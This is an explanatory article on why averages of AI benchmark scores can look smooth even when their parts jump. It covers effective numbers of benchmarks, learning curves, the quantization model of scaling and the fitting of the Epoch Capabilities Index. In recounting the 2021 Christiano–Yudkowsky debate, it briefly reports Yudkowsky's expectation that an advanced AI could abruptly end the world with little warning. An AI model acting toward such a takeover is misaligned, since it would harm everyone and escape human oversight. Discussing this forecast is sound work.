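| 40 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 11.9 |

With 40 benchmarks, a correlation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation of the average's quarterly gain from 3.4 to 12.3 points, more than twice the mean gain of 5. In this example, a correlation of 0.3 means that when one benchmark jumps, any other has about a one-in-three chance of jumping in the same quarter, compared with one in twenty if they were independent. The average would stay nearly flat for many quarters and rise by a large amount in a few. Increasing the number of benchmarks to 1,000 would barely reduce the standard deviation.

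A correlation of 0.05 between benchmarks would be hard to detect by comparing two of them, but with 1,000 benchmarks it makes the average's gains about seven times as variable as they would be if the benchmarks were uncorrelated.

Regular spacing corresponds to a slight negative correlation. If exactly two of the 40 benchmarks jump in each quarter, the average gains exactly 5 points every quarter, so the variance of its gains is zero. Setting the variance formula to zero gives r = −1/39, or about −0.026. This small correlation removes all the unevenness between quarters, even though it only lowers the chance that two particular benchmarks jump in the same quarter from 5% to 2.6%.

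Benchmarks can measure the same ability even when the correlation between their gains is low. In the staggered example, one capability determines all five scores, but the scores rise at different times because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. The correlation between their gains over a short interval may therefore be near zero or negative. Conversely, scores for unrelated skills could rise together if a developer trained a model on all of them before the same release.

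### When some benchmarks count for more

A plain average gives each benchmark a weight of 1/N. If the weights differ but still add up to 1, and the gains are independent with the same variance, the variance of the weighted average's gain is s² × Σw², where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. Comparing this with s²/N gives an effective number of benchmarks:

effective number = 1 / Σw²

Forty equally weighted benchmarks have an effective number of 40. If one benchmark carries half the weight and the other 39 share the rest equally, the effective number falls to 3.9. The standard deviation of the quarterly gain in the five-year example then rises from 3.4 to 11 points, nearly as much as with a correlation of 0.3, even though the jumps are still independent. When the dominant benchmark jumps, the weighted average gains at least 50 points in that quarter.

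Economists have studied the same problem in national output, which adds up the work of a very large number of firms. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) showed that the good and bad luck of individual firms need not cancel out when the distribution of firm sizes has a fat tail, meaning that a few firms are enormously larger than the rest. He found that events particular to the 100 largest US firms appear to explain about one-third of the variation in output growth. This is plausible because those firms' sales amount to about 30% of US GDP, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Is Real Business Cycle Theory Dead?* (2009).

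Firm sizes follow Zipf's law, as Marginal Revolution notes. In the law's simplest form, the second-largest item is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. If 40 benchmarks were weighted in those proportions, their effective number would be about 11. With 1,000 benchmarks it would still be only 34, because the first few would keep much of the weight. Adding benchmarks smooths an index weighted this way far more slowly than it smooths a plain average.

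Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies. This fits the effective-number argument, since a small economy has fewer firms to spread the shocks over. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean's *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations* examined the sales of all French firms from 1990 to 2007 and found that events specific to single firms contributed about as much to the volatility of total sales as events shared by firms in the same sector or country. So even in a large economy, separate shocks can still affect the total if the weights are unequal enough.

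People choose how much weight a benchmark gets in an average, whereas a firm's weight in national output depends on how much it produces. Scores also stop at 100%, so in a plain average of N benchmarks, none can add more than 100/N points. Part of the smoothness therefore comes from the averaging method, regardless of how much the skills matter in practice.

### The dispute over which average to use

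This issue came up in a 2021 online debate about how suddenly AI would advance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected mostly gradual progress because technology usually improves gradually in fields that attract a lot of money and effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, thought general intelligence might start working once enough pieces were in place, and then advance quickly.

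The argument about averaging came from readers of the debate. One reader objected that Christiano's position depended on where one drew the boundary of a field. A successful start-up or the first aeroplane looks like a leap within a narrow field, but a smaller change within a broader one. Another reader replied that the position predicted this, since progress should look more uneven as the boundary gets narrower. The first reader accepted that narrow subfields average out, then asked which measure to use when averaging them.

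The reader's example was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The bomb might cause only a fairly small jump in an average over all the subfields of military technology, but its effect on war was far larger than that jump would suggest. If a few advances have most of the impact, an average weighted by impact will still move in jumps.

Each reader was right about a different kind of average. Subfields cancel out when there are many independent ones of similar weight, as the 1/N term shows. The reply about impact concerns unequal weights, which can make the effective number of subfields small however many there are. Neither reader established how unevenly impact is distributed across AI skills, and benchmark scores cannot show this because they do not measure how much a skill matters in practice.

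The defender of averaging also argued that real projects involve many small practical problems even after an important new idea. If so, a heavily weighted advance might arrive in stages, which would smooth an impact-weighted average even with unequal weights. Averaging does not imply that an advance will arrive in stages, so this has to be checked for each one.

Yudkowsky also accepted that some aggregates stay smooth even when their parts change abruptly. He expected world economic output to stay on trend until an advanced AI abruptly ended the world. He thought a smooth output curve would give little warning, because the decisive change could happen in a part of the world that had not yet affected the total.

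### What a smooth average excludes

A smooth average does set a limit on how many benchmarks can jump at once. Suppose the average uses the best score reached so far on each benchmark, so that no score ever falls. If the average gains at most g points in any quarter, the number of benchmarks that can gain J points or more in the same quarter is at most:

N × g / J

If 40 benchmarks rise from 0% to 100% over five years, their average score rises by a mean of 5 points a quarter, and the limit for any one quarter under the twice-the-mean rule is 10. This rules out a quarter in which more than eight benchmarks gain 50 points each, or more than four go from 0% to 100%. But it allows a quarter in which 20 benchmarks gain 20 points each, which many people would call a broad leap. Excluding that would require a limit below 10 points.

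The limit applies only to benchmarks in the average. A model can improve abruptly at a skill without changing the average if none of those benchmarks tests the skill, or if the ones that do are already saturated.

A smooth record also doesn't rule out a common jump after it ends. During the debate, Yudkowsky argued that even uneven progress must look slow most of the time. If progress were uneven, he said, Christiano's view would gain a little support in most weeks, and his own would gain more once every year or two. If common jumps came at random, once every five years on average, a five-year record would contain none about 37% of the time. Five smooth years would therefore be evidence against frequent common jumps, but only weak evidence against one or two a decade.

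## Smooth averages over abrupt parts in animal learning and network training

Nobody can directly observe the ability behind a benchmark index, but researchers studying animal learning and network training can observe both a smooth average and its parts. Psychologists have records of individual animals as well as group averages, and machine-learning researchers can measure a network's loss on individual predictions as well as its mean loss.

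### Group learning curves

Psychologists often draw a learning curve by averaging all subjects' performance on each block of trials. In 1956 the psychologist William Estes warned that such a curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, he concluded that averaged data generally cannot show what form individual learning takes.

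Suppose ten rats are learning to press a lever. The first rat switches from never pressing to always pressing at trial 10, the second at trial 20, and so on. In another group of ten, every rat's chance of pressing rises from zero by one percentage point per trial. Both groups average 50% at trial 50 and 100% at trial 100. But at trial 50 the first group has five rats at 100% and five at 0%, while every rat in the second group is at 50%. You can tell which kind of learning took place from the differences between rats, which the average leaves out.

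In the 1930s, the psychologist Krechevsky insisted on studying individual animals. *Slow or sudden*, a review, recounts that most researchers instead moved to faster experiments on groups of small animals. They came to see learning from reward as slow and gradual, partly because averaging hid how quickly many animals went from naive to expert.

In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam compared individual and group learning curves from several standard experiments on pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. Individual animals usually began responding abruptly, often in nearly a single step, after delays that varied from animal to animal. The researchers argued that averaging produced the gradual group curve. They also proposed describing each animal's record with a Weibull function, a flexible curve with one parameter for when the response appears and another for how abruptly it rises.

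Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed up on that proposal with rats learning to approach a food dispenser. His results were less clear-cut. Individual rats often started responding late, but their responding then rose relatively gradually. A second curve fitted each rat's record just as well. In this curve, the learned association strengthens from the first trial, fastest at the start, but the rat responds only after the strength passes a threshold. A rat that doesn't respond for many trials may therefore be learning all along, much as a model can improve for some time before it gets its first perfect answer.

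Averaging can make an abrupt change look gradual even within one animal's record. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus*, a study of the cerebellum, describes monkeys that went from a mix of right and wrong responses to near-perfect performance almost in a single step. If a monkey switches from 50% to 100% correct halfway through a block of 20 trials, the block averages 75%, suggesting an intermediate stage that never existed. The researchers avoided this by fitting a curve to the individual trials.

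Individual records can also mislead, because a few right or wrong responses can look like a change in ability. Almost fifty years later, Estes returned to the problem in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005), which compares the risks of fitting a model to individuals with those of fitting it to averages.

Averaging can change a curve's mathematical form as well as smooth it. Suppose each learner loses a constant fraction of the remaining error per trial, so that a learner with rate r has e^(−rt) of the original error left after t trials. If the rates vary between learners and follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the group's average error is:

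average error = 1 / (1 + mt)

With a mean rate of 0.1, the group still has 9% of its initial error after 100 trials and 1% after 1,000. A learner with exactly the mean rate has about 0.005% left after 100 trials. The group seems to slow down because its fast learners have finished and only the slow ones are still improving. After many trials, the group's average error follows a power law, in which ten times as much practice cuts the error to a tenth, although no individual learner's error falls that way.

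Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that averaging data across learners had misled psychologists about the effects of practice, which many of them described with a power law. They found that exponential curves fitted individual learners better than power laws did, and that averaging biased the comparison towards the power law.

### The quantization model

The scaling-law curve for a neural network's loss is also a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this smooth curve is an average over many small jumps. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned each one or not. They also assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequency with which each is needed for prediction follows a power law.

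If skills are numbered from the most to the least common, the chance that a random prediction needs skill k is:

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The positive constant α sets how quickly skills become rarer. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To keep the calculation simple, suppose that each prediction needs just one skill. Its loss is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. A network that knows the first n skills then has a mean loss of:

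loss = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The bracket contains the chance of needing a skill the network has not yet learned. Replacing the sum with an integral from n to infinity gives n^−α / α, so:

loss ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

Apart from the floor a, the loss is proportional to n^−α, which is a power law. For α = 1, the exact sums are:

| Skills learned | Loss left above the floor | Removed by the latest skill, as a share of the total |
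|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

The 100th skill removes only about 0.006% of the total, even though the network goes from not having the skill at all to having it completely. That is about 1% of what is left at that point, while the 10th skill removes nearly 10% of what is left when it is learned. So even a chart with a logarithmic axis becomes smoother as the network learns more.

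The weights in this example are so unequal that the infinite list of skills counts as only 2.5 equally weighted ones under the formula for the effective number of benchmarks. The loss curve is still smooth because the network learns the most heavily weighted skills first. If it learned the skills in random order, the loss could stay high for a long time and then fall by 61% of the total when the network learned the most common one.

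Michaud and colleagues then relate the number of skills learned, n, to network size and training data. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the network's size N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. They also assume that the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. A training set of D examples contains about D × p(n) examples of skill n, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, halving this loss takes a network twice as large or four times as much data, provided nothing else limits it.

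### Networks trained on known skills

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built multitask sparse parity, a problem made of 500 known subtasks. The network receives a string of 100 zeros and ones and must determine whether three particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The three positions differ between subtasks, and extra inputs identify the subtask. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

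They trained simple networks with one hidden layer, varying the layer from 10 to 500 units and, separately, the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The mean loss fell roughly along the predicted power laws. Loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The results were noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, perhaps because random starting values affected which subtasks a network learned.

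The loss falls whenever the network gives the correct answer a higher probability, so strict scoring did not cause these drops. The choice of problem probably encouraged them. A network that uses only two of the three positions can still do no better than chance, because the third can make the total odd or even. The experiment shows that abrupt learning of separate subtasks can produce a smooth power law, but the researchers chose subtasks on which partial learning helps very little.

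Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the shape of each drop. Their model already contains the functions that solve the subtasks and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. That strength, R, is the product of two adjustable numbers, as if the skill had to pass through two layers of a network. When both numbers are near zero, neither can improve the output much, so both change slowly. As one grows, it speeds up the growth of the other. If the two numbers are equal, R changes at the rate:

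dR/dT = 2ηp × R × (S − R)

Here T is training time, η is the learning rate, p is how often the skill appears and S is the strength that solves the subtask perfectly. Growth is slow at first because R is small, and slow at the end because S − R is small. Starting from strength R₀, the solution is:

R / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) × e^(−2ηpST))

This is a logistic curve, the same shape that the ECI uses to convert capability into an expected score, but with training time in place of capability. If a skill starts at 0.1% of its full strength, it reaches 50% when 2ηpST is about 6.9, and it rises from 10% to 90% as 2ηpST increases by 4.4. A skill that appears a tenth as often takes ten times as long to reach 50% and ten times as long to rise from 10% to 90%. A rare skill therefore appears more gradually when plotted against training steps, although its curve is just as steep on a logarithmic time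 axis.

The model's scaling exponents for network size, data and training time match those of the quantization model. Nam and colleagues also give an exponent for computation, which they define as network size multiplied by training time. Learning N skills takes a network size proportional to N and training time proportional to N^(α+1), so it takes computation proportional to N^(α+2). Since the loss is proportional to N^−α, it is proportional to computation raised to the power −α/(α+2) when developers balance network size and training time well.

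A real network must discover the parity functions itself, which takes longer. Nam and colleagues found that a two-layer network trained on a single skill learned about 22 times more slowly than their model. They used that one measurement to predict how a network would learn five skills, and the prediction captured the order and timing of the five rises. They found an equivalent result over training time for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

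So an abrupt gain can sometimes be predicted. In this case, though, no skill depended on another, and the researchers had a full list of the skills and how common each one was, which developers of language models don't have.

Skills may also build on each other. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, therefore make the order in which a network learns skills depend on difficulty as well as frequency. In their account, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that need it. The network can therefore learn a rarer skill first if it is much easier.

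They first trained a network on 64 independent parity tasks, each with two relevant positions. The weighted average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. The network generally learned more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one shared across tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the task's own parity can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0, which happens half the time. Otherwise the two answers are equally likely, so its average uncertainty is half a bit. In the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the loss leveled off near this value, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

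When tasks share a part, the network can improve on several of them at once. As soon as it learns the shared part, it can complete any task whose other part it has already learned. If many tasks are missing only the shared part, their losses fall together, and the average falls with them. This can't happen in the original parity problem because its subtasks are independent.

### Hidden steps in language models

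For language models, nobody knows the list of skills in advance. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of openly available models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They measured loss on about 10 million tokens of text that the models had not trained on. Across the six smaller models, mean loss scaled as parameter count to the power −0.083, while the largest model did not fit the trend. Under the quantization model's assumptions, a network with this exponent must learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its loss above the floor.

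The mean loss did not represent the loss on a typical token. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, though more typically it improved at several sizes.

Michaud and colleagues borrow two words from genetics to explain this. A prediction that depends on one skill is monogenic, like a trait controlled by one gene, and a prediction that depends on several is polygenic. The loss on a polygenic prediction can fall gradually as the model learns one skill after another. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute with loss curves alone, because an abrupt curve is consistent with a single skill and a gradual curve with many small ones.

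Michaud and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of the skills themselves. For each prediction, they calculated the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the loss. Predictions with similar gradients probably rely on similar parts of the network. When the researchers grouped these predictions together, many groups corresponded to a recognisable behaviour. The groups' sizes roughly followed a power law compatible with the measured scaling exponent, though the researchers call this finding tentative. It supports the assumption about frequencies more directly than the assumption that models learn each skill in one step.

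Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the skills that contribute to a single prediction. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in the loss in two ways. It treats every example separately instead of averaging them, and it divides the movement of the network's parameters during training into a set of fixed directions. For one example and one direction, the main part of the calculation is:

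contribution ≈ (slope of the example's loss in that direction) × (distance the network moved in that direction)

A further term corrects for the curvature of the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the overall loss has the highest curvature at different points in training, and drop those that bring no overall improvement. They then add up each example's contributions over time into a curve and group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

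One test of POLCA used a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, because the network learned each position at a different time, but they did not isolate carrying, the step of adding 1 from the column to the right. In the best group found with ordinary loss curves, 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group.

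A second network had 40 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues kept 26 directions, 22 of which had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its contribution to the loss changed suddenly while the ordinary loss stayed smooth. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, the loss on similar phrases with other uses, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. An average can therefore look smooth even when its parts change at the same moment, because gains and losses cancel out.

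For addition, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. A breakthrough counts as hidden if it starts after step 1,000, when the mean loss has levelled off. Its start is the point where the curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 35.5% therefore measures how many groups changed late, and determining whether they changed abruptly requires looking at the shapes of their curves.

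For a given direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also leave out examples whose loss rises overall, which removes nearly half of the addition tokens and more than half of the Wikipedia tokens on average. They acknowledge that their directions may mix several concepts and that they tested only small models. Applying the method to larger models would require many saved copies from training and a way to choose the directions that takes less computation.

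Minniti and colleagues looked for separate skills in a transformer that learned to write numbers as English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They trained it on 300 numbers, saved copies during training, and extracted 13 candidate skills from those copies. Three skills developed almost entirely before the first saved copy, and the others developed in separate intervals between about 250 and 1,500 training steps. A simplified model built from the skills matched the transformer's preferred next word 84.7% of the time.

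The agreement suggests that the extracted skills capture much of what the transformer does. But the extraction method assumes that each prediction either needs a given skill or doesn't, and number naming follows a short list of rules. Minniti and colleagues say it is unclear how far abrupt learning extends to complex skills, which may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines. They have not tested their approach on large language models or on ordinary text.

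### From learning curves to benchmark indices

In several of these cases, the average is smooth although its parts change in steps. The same could be true of a benchmark index, but the animal and network results do not show that it is. Many of Harris's rats learned gradually, and their group curve would also have been smooth.

A group learning curve averages different animals on one task, and a training curve averages different predictions by one network. The ECI's frontier compares separate models, often from different companies, which may differ in size, training data and training method. A network that learns carrying at step 2,000 does so during continuous training, which researchers can sample every few steps. When a new model scores 50 points higher than the last one, the developer may have changed a dozen things at once, and outsiders have no intermediate versions to test.

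The loss and a benchmark average also weight skills differently, so a smooth loss curve does not guarantee a smooth benchmark average. The loss weights each skill by how often the training text requires it, so a rare skill barely affects the mean, but a benchmark can consist entirely of tasks that need that skill. In the example with α = 1, learning the 100th skill removes 0.006% of the loss above the floor, but if it raised one benchmark from 0% to 100%, it would add 2.4 points to a plain average of 41 benchmarks.

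Benchmarks are also much coarser parts than a parity subtask or a carried digit. A programming or mathematics benchmark probably draws on many skills, so its score could rise gradually even if a model learned each skill abruptly.

A closer comparison would test copies of one large model, saved at many points during training, on a set of benchmarks with scores that give partial credit. The study of Meta's OPT models did part of this and found that accuracy on six tasks rose smoothly during training. Each accuracy was an average over many questions, so the model could still have learned some of them in a single step.

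## How the Epoch Capabilities Index places every benchmark on one scale

Epoch AI calculates the ECI by finding the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce published scores on the logistic curve. The approach comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A sudden gain on one benchmark raises a plain average by a fixed amount, but this method can attribute the gain to the benchmark instead of the model.

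### Fitting the curves

Ho and colleagues fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The minimum of four scores per model excludes models that would do little to connect one benchmark with another.

The fit has one capability for each of the 179 models, and one difficulty and one slope for each of the 38 benchmarks, for a total of 255 parameters. Two of these only set the zero and the unit of the scale, which leaves 253 to estimate, with about five scores per parameter.

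Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that took several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 90%, a difference of 2.2 in log-odds, so B is 2.2 units more capable. On the harder one, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%, which puts C another 2.2 units higher. C is therefore 4.4 units above A, although they never took the same benchmark. In practice the slopes are also unknown, and estimating them requires more overlap between the sets of models that took each benchmark.

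To find the best values, Ho and colleagues' program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual score − predicted score)² + penalty

The penalty grows with the squares of the estimates, so it discourages extreme values where few scores constrain them. Statisticians call this method regularised least squares.

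Benchmarks count unequally towards a model's capability score, unlike in a plain average. Least squares weights each benchmark's prediction error by how steep its curve is at the model's expected score. A benchmark on which the model should score 50% therefore has about 25 times the weight of one with the same slope parameter on which it should score 99%.

The weights also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. The fit uses one average score per benchmark, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

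The fitted curves account for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The overall trend doesn't depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, the frontier's estimated yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on benchmarks the companies ignore. That difference equals less than three months of frontier progress and is small enough to be due to chance.

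### Setting the zero and the unit

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gap C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because a(C − D) stays the same.

Ho and colleagues removed this freedom by choosing one benchmark, a common-sense language test called WinoGrande, and giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150:

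ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

With the values above, one of the original units equals about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51 original units, converts to 146.7 points, close to the 147.1 in Epoch AI's later table. The frontier's gain of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year.

These conventions cannot make a crooked trend straight, because stretching and shifting a scale changes every gap by the same factor. A gain twice as large as another stays twice as large.

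### What the Bayesian version changed

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The logistic curve is unchanged.

| | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI's current method |
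|---|---|---|
| Fitting method | Least squares with a penalty | Bayesian |
| Random variation in scores | Treated alike everywhere | Differs by benchmark, shrinks near 0% and 100% |
| Scores a model needs | At least four | At least four between 10% and 90% |
| Zero and unit during fitting | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Difficulties add up to 0, and slopes have a geometric mean of 1 |
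| Published value | Best-fitting value, rescaled | Average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval |

The new treatment of random variation gives scores near the ends of the scale more influence. If the expected score is μ, the method expects actual scores to vary around it with this standard deviation:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ is the benchmark's own noise level. If σ is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. Missing the expected score by 5 points is therefore within normal noise at 50% but well outside it at 99%.

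Epoch AI models this variation with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes perfect scores to 99.9% and zeros to 0.1% before fitting. The cut-off is partly arbitrary, and a different one could change the results, because 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9 and 99.99% has log-odds of 9.2. Tim H criticised this adjustment.

The Bayesian fit also needs starting assumptions about which values are plausible. Epoch AI lets capabilities and difficulties fall anywhere in a wide range. It assumes that slopes cluster around a typical value and uses the scores to estimate how much they vary.

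Epoch AI rescales each plausible set of values so that the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stay fixed. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's ECI may also shift slightly when the organisation adds results for other models, because it fits all the data together.

### How the fit treats a jump

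Suppose many earlier tests have established that three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the models then score 2%, 50% and 98% on a new benchmark. A chart of that benchmark shows a jump of 48 points from the second model to the third.

The middle model scores 50%, so the benchmark's difficulty is 1. The top model is one unit above that and scores 98%, so the slope is ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. The same curve fits the bottom model's score of 2%.

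| Capability from other tests | Score on the new benchmark | Prediction with slope 1 | Prediction with slope 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 98% |

With a slope of 3.9, the predictions match the scores without any change to the models' estimated capabilities. The benchmark's narrow range explains the leap.

If every benchmark's slope were fixed at 1, the predictions for the top and bottom models would be 25 points off. The fit could reduce those errors only by moving the models further apart, so part of the jump would show up in their capability scores. Giving each benchmark its own slope lets the ECI absorb a separate jump.

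Difficulty and slope can also fit a much sharper jump. If the three scores were 2%, 2% and 98%, a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 7.8 would match the last two and miss the first by only 2 points. These two parameters can fit almost any single jump on a benchmark, as long as more capable models score at least as well as less capable ones.

The fit cannot account for a jump that breaks this order. Suppose the other tests also give a fourth model a capability of 1, but it scores 98% on the new benchmark. The curve gives one expected score for each capability, so it cannot predict both 50% and 98%. The mismatch remains as a residual or slightly raises the fourth model's estimated capability.

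A jump on many benchmarks at once has a different effect. Suppose the three original models have also taken ten established benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The best of the three scores 73% on each, and a new model scores 95% on all ten. A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.9, which at this slope and difficulty gives the new model a capability of 3.9. That is 1.9 units above the previous leader, nearly twice the earlier gap between neighbouring models.

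Steeper slopes would fit those results less well. To keep the new model at a capability of 3, all ten benchmarks would need slopes of about 1.5. The curves would then predict scores of 19% and 81% for the weakest and strongest of the older models, which actually scored 27% and 73%, an error of 8 points on each test. The older scores limit how steep the curves can be, so the new model's estimated capability has to rise.

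Older scores help less if a common jump appears only on new benchmarks. Suppose two models have both saturated the old tests, but the previous leader scores 2% on every new one and the new model scores 98%. That is a rise of 7.8 in log-odds, which a capability gap of 1 with slopes of 7.8 fits as well as a gap of 7.8 with slopes of 1. The estimated gap then depends heavily on the penalty in the first version, or on the assumption about typical slopes in the Bayesian one. It is disputed whether the composite has correctly recorded real changes of pace, especially in 2024.

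### Why the straight trend is a finding

Epoch AI fits the capability scores without using release dates and plots them against time only afterward. The frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, but the same method would have produced a curved or stepped line if the scores had implied one.

The fit doesn't use training computation either, so it doesn't assume any relationship between computation and capability. Ho and colleagues compared the two in three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. Capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. On average, ten times as much computation added about 0.39 of the original units, or 9 ECI points. Four models per generation are too few to establish a law, and the estimates for the three generations ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46 units.

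Dates still affect the data indirectly, because people design new benchmarks for current models and test new models mainly on recent benchmarks. The fit does not account for how the scores came to be collected, so the straight trend describes models and benchmarks that developed together.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

We need an interval scale to say that progress was steady, or twice as fast in one year as in another. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, but accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It also interprets a change in the trend's slope as progress speeding up or slowing down.

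Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August. He argues that the link function determines the size of the ECI's intervals, and that the scores cannot show whether the link function is right.

The table shows the effect for four models on one benchmark. The third column uses the logistic curve with a slope of 1. The last column uses a straight line that is as steep as the logistic curve at its midpoint and stops at 0% and 100%.

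| Model | Score | Capability above the first model, logistic | Capability above the first model, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 73% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 88% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 95% | 3 | 1.8 |

With the logistic curve, progress from model to model is perfectly steady, while with the straight line each gain is smaller than the one before. The models are in the same order in both columns.

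Ho and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve to their full data. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped straight line for 86.8%, a difference too small to favor either.

The choice of link function usually matters less with many benchmarks than it does in the table. A model that scores 95% on an easy benchmark may score 50% on a harder one. Scores near 50% affect the fit most, and the logistic curve is nearly straight there. Lewis accepts that another link function would leave the broad rise much the same and mainly change small differences between models.

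His more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Epoch AI can shift and stretch each curve, but it always remains logistic. If we required only that more capable models get higher expected scores on every benchmark, we could replace capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 4. A benchmark on which those three models score 27%, 50% and 73% would then have a curve that rises 23 points over the first unit and another 23 over the next three. The curve would no longer be logistic, but it would fit the scores exactly, and we could redraw every other benchmark's curve in the same way.

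Without the shared shape, any other set of numbers in the same order would work too, so the scores would show only which models are more capable, not how much more capable they are. Psychologists use a method called Mokken scaling that doesn't assume a shared shape, and it produces only a ranking.

The unit would have a clearer meaning if we assumed that all benchmarks had the same slope, because one extra point of capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. The slopes differ in the ECI, so in Epoch AI's worked example, one point multiplies the odds by 1.08 on WeirdML and by 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Equal slopes still would not fully satisfy Lewis, who doubts that the odds of answering test questions correctly measure skill itself in even steps.

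Lewis also reports that ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own rank order. This is a concession, because it means the chart would look much the same if we replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which would discard nearly all the information about the intervals between scores.

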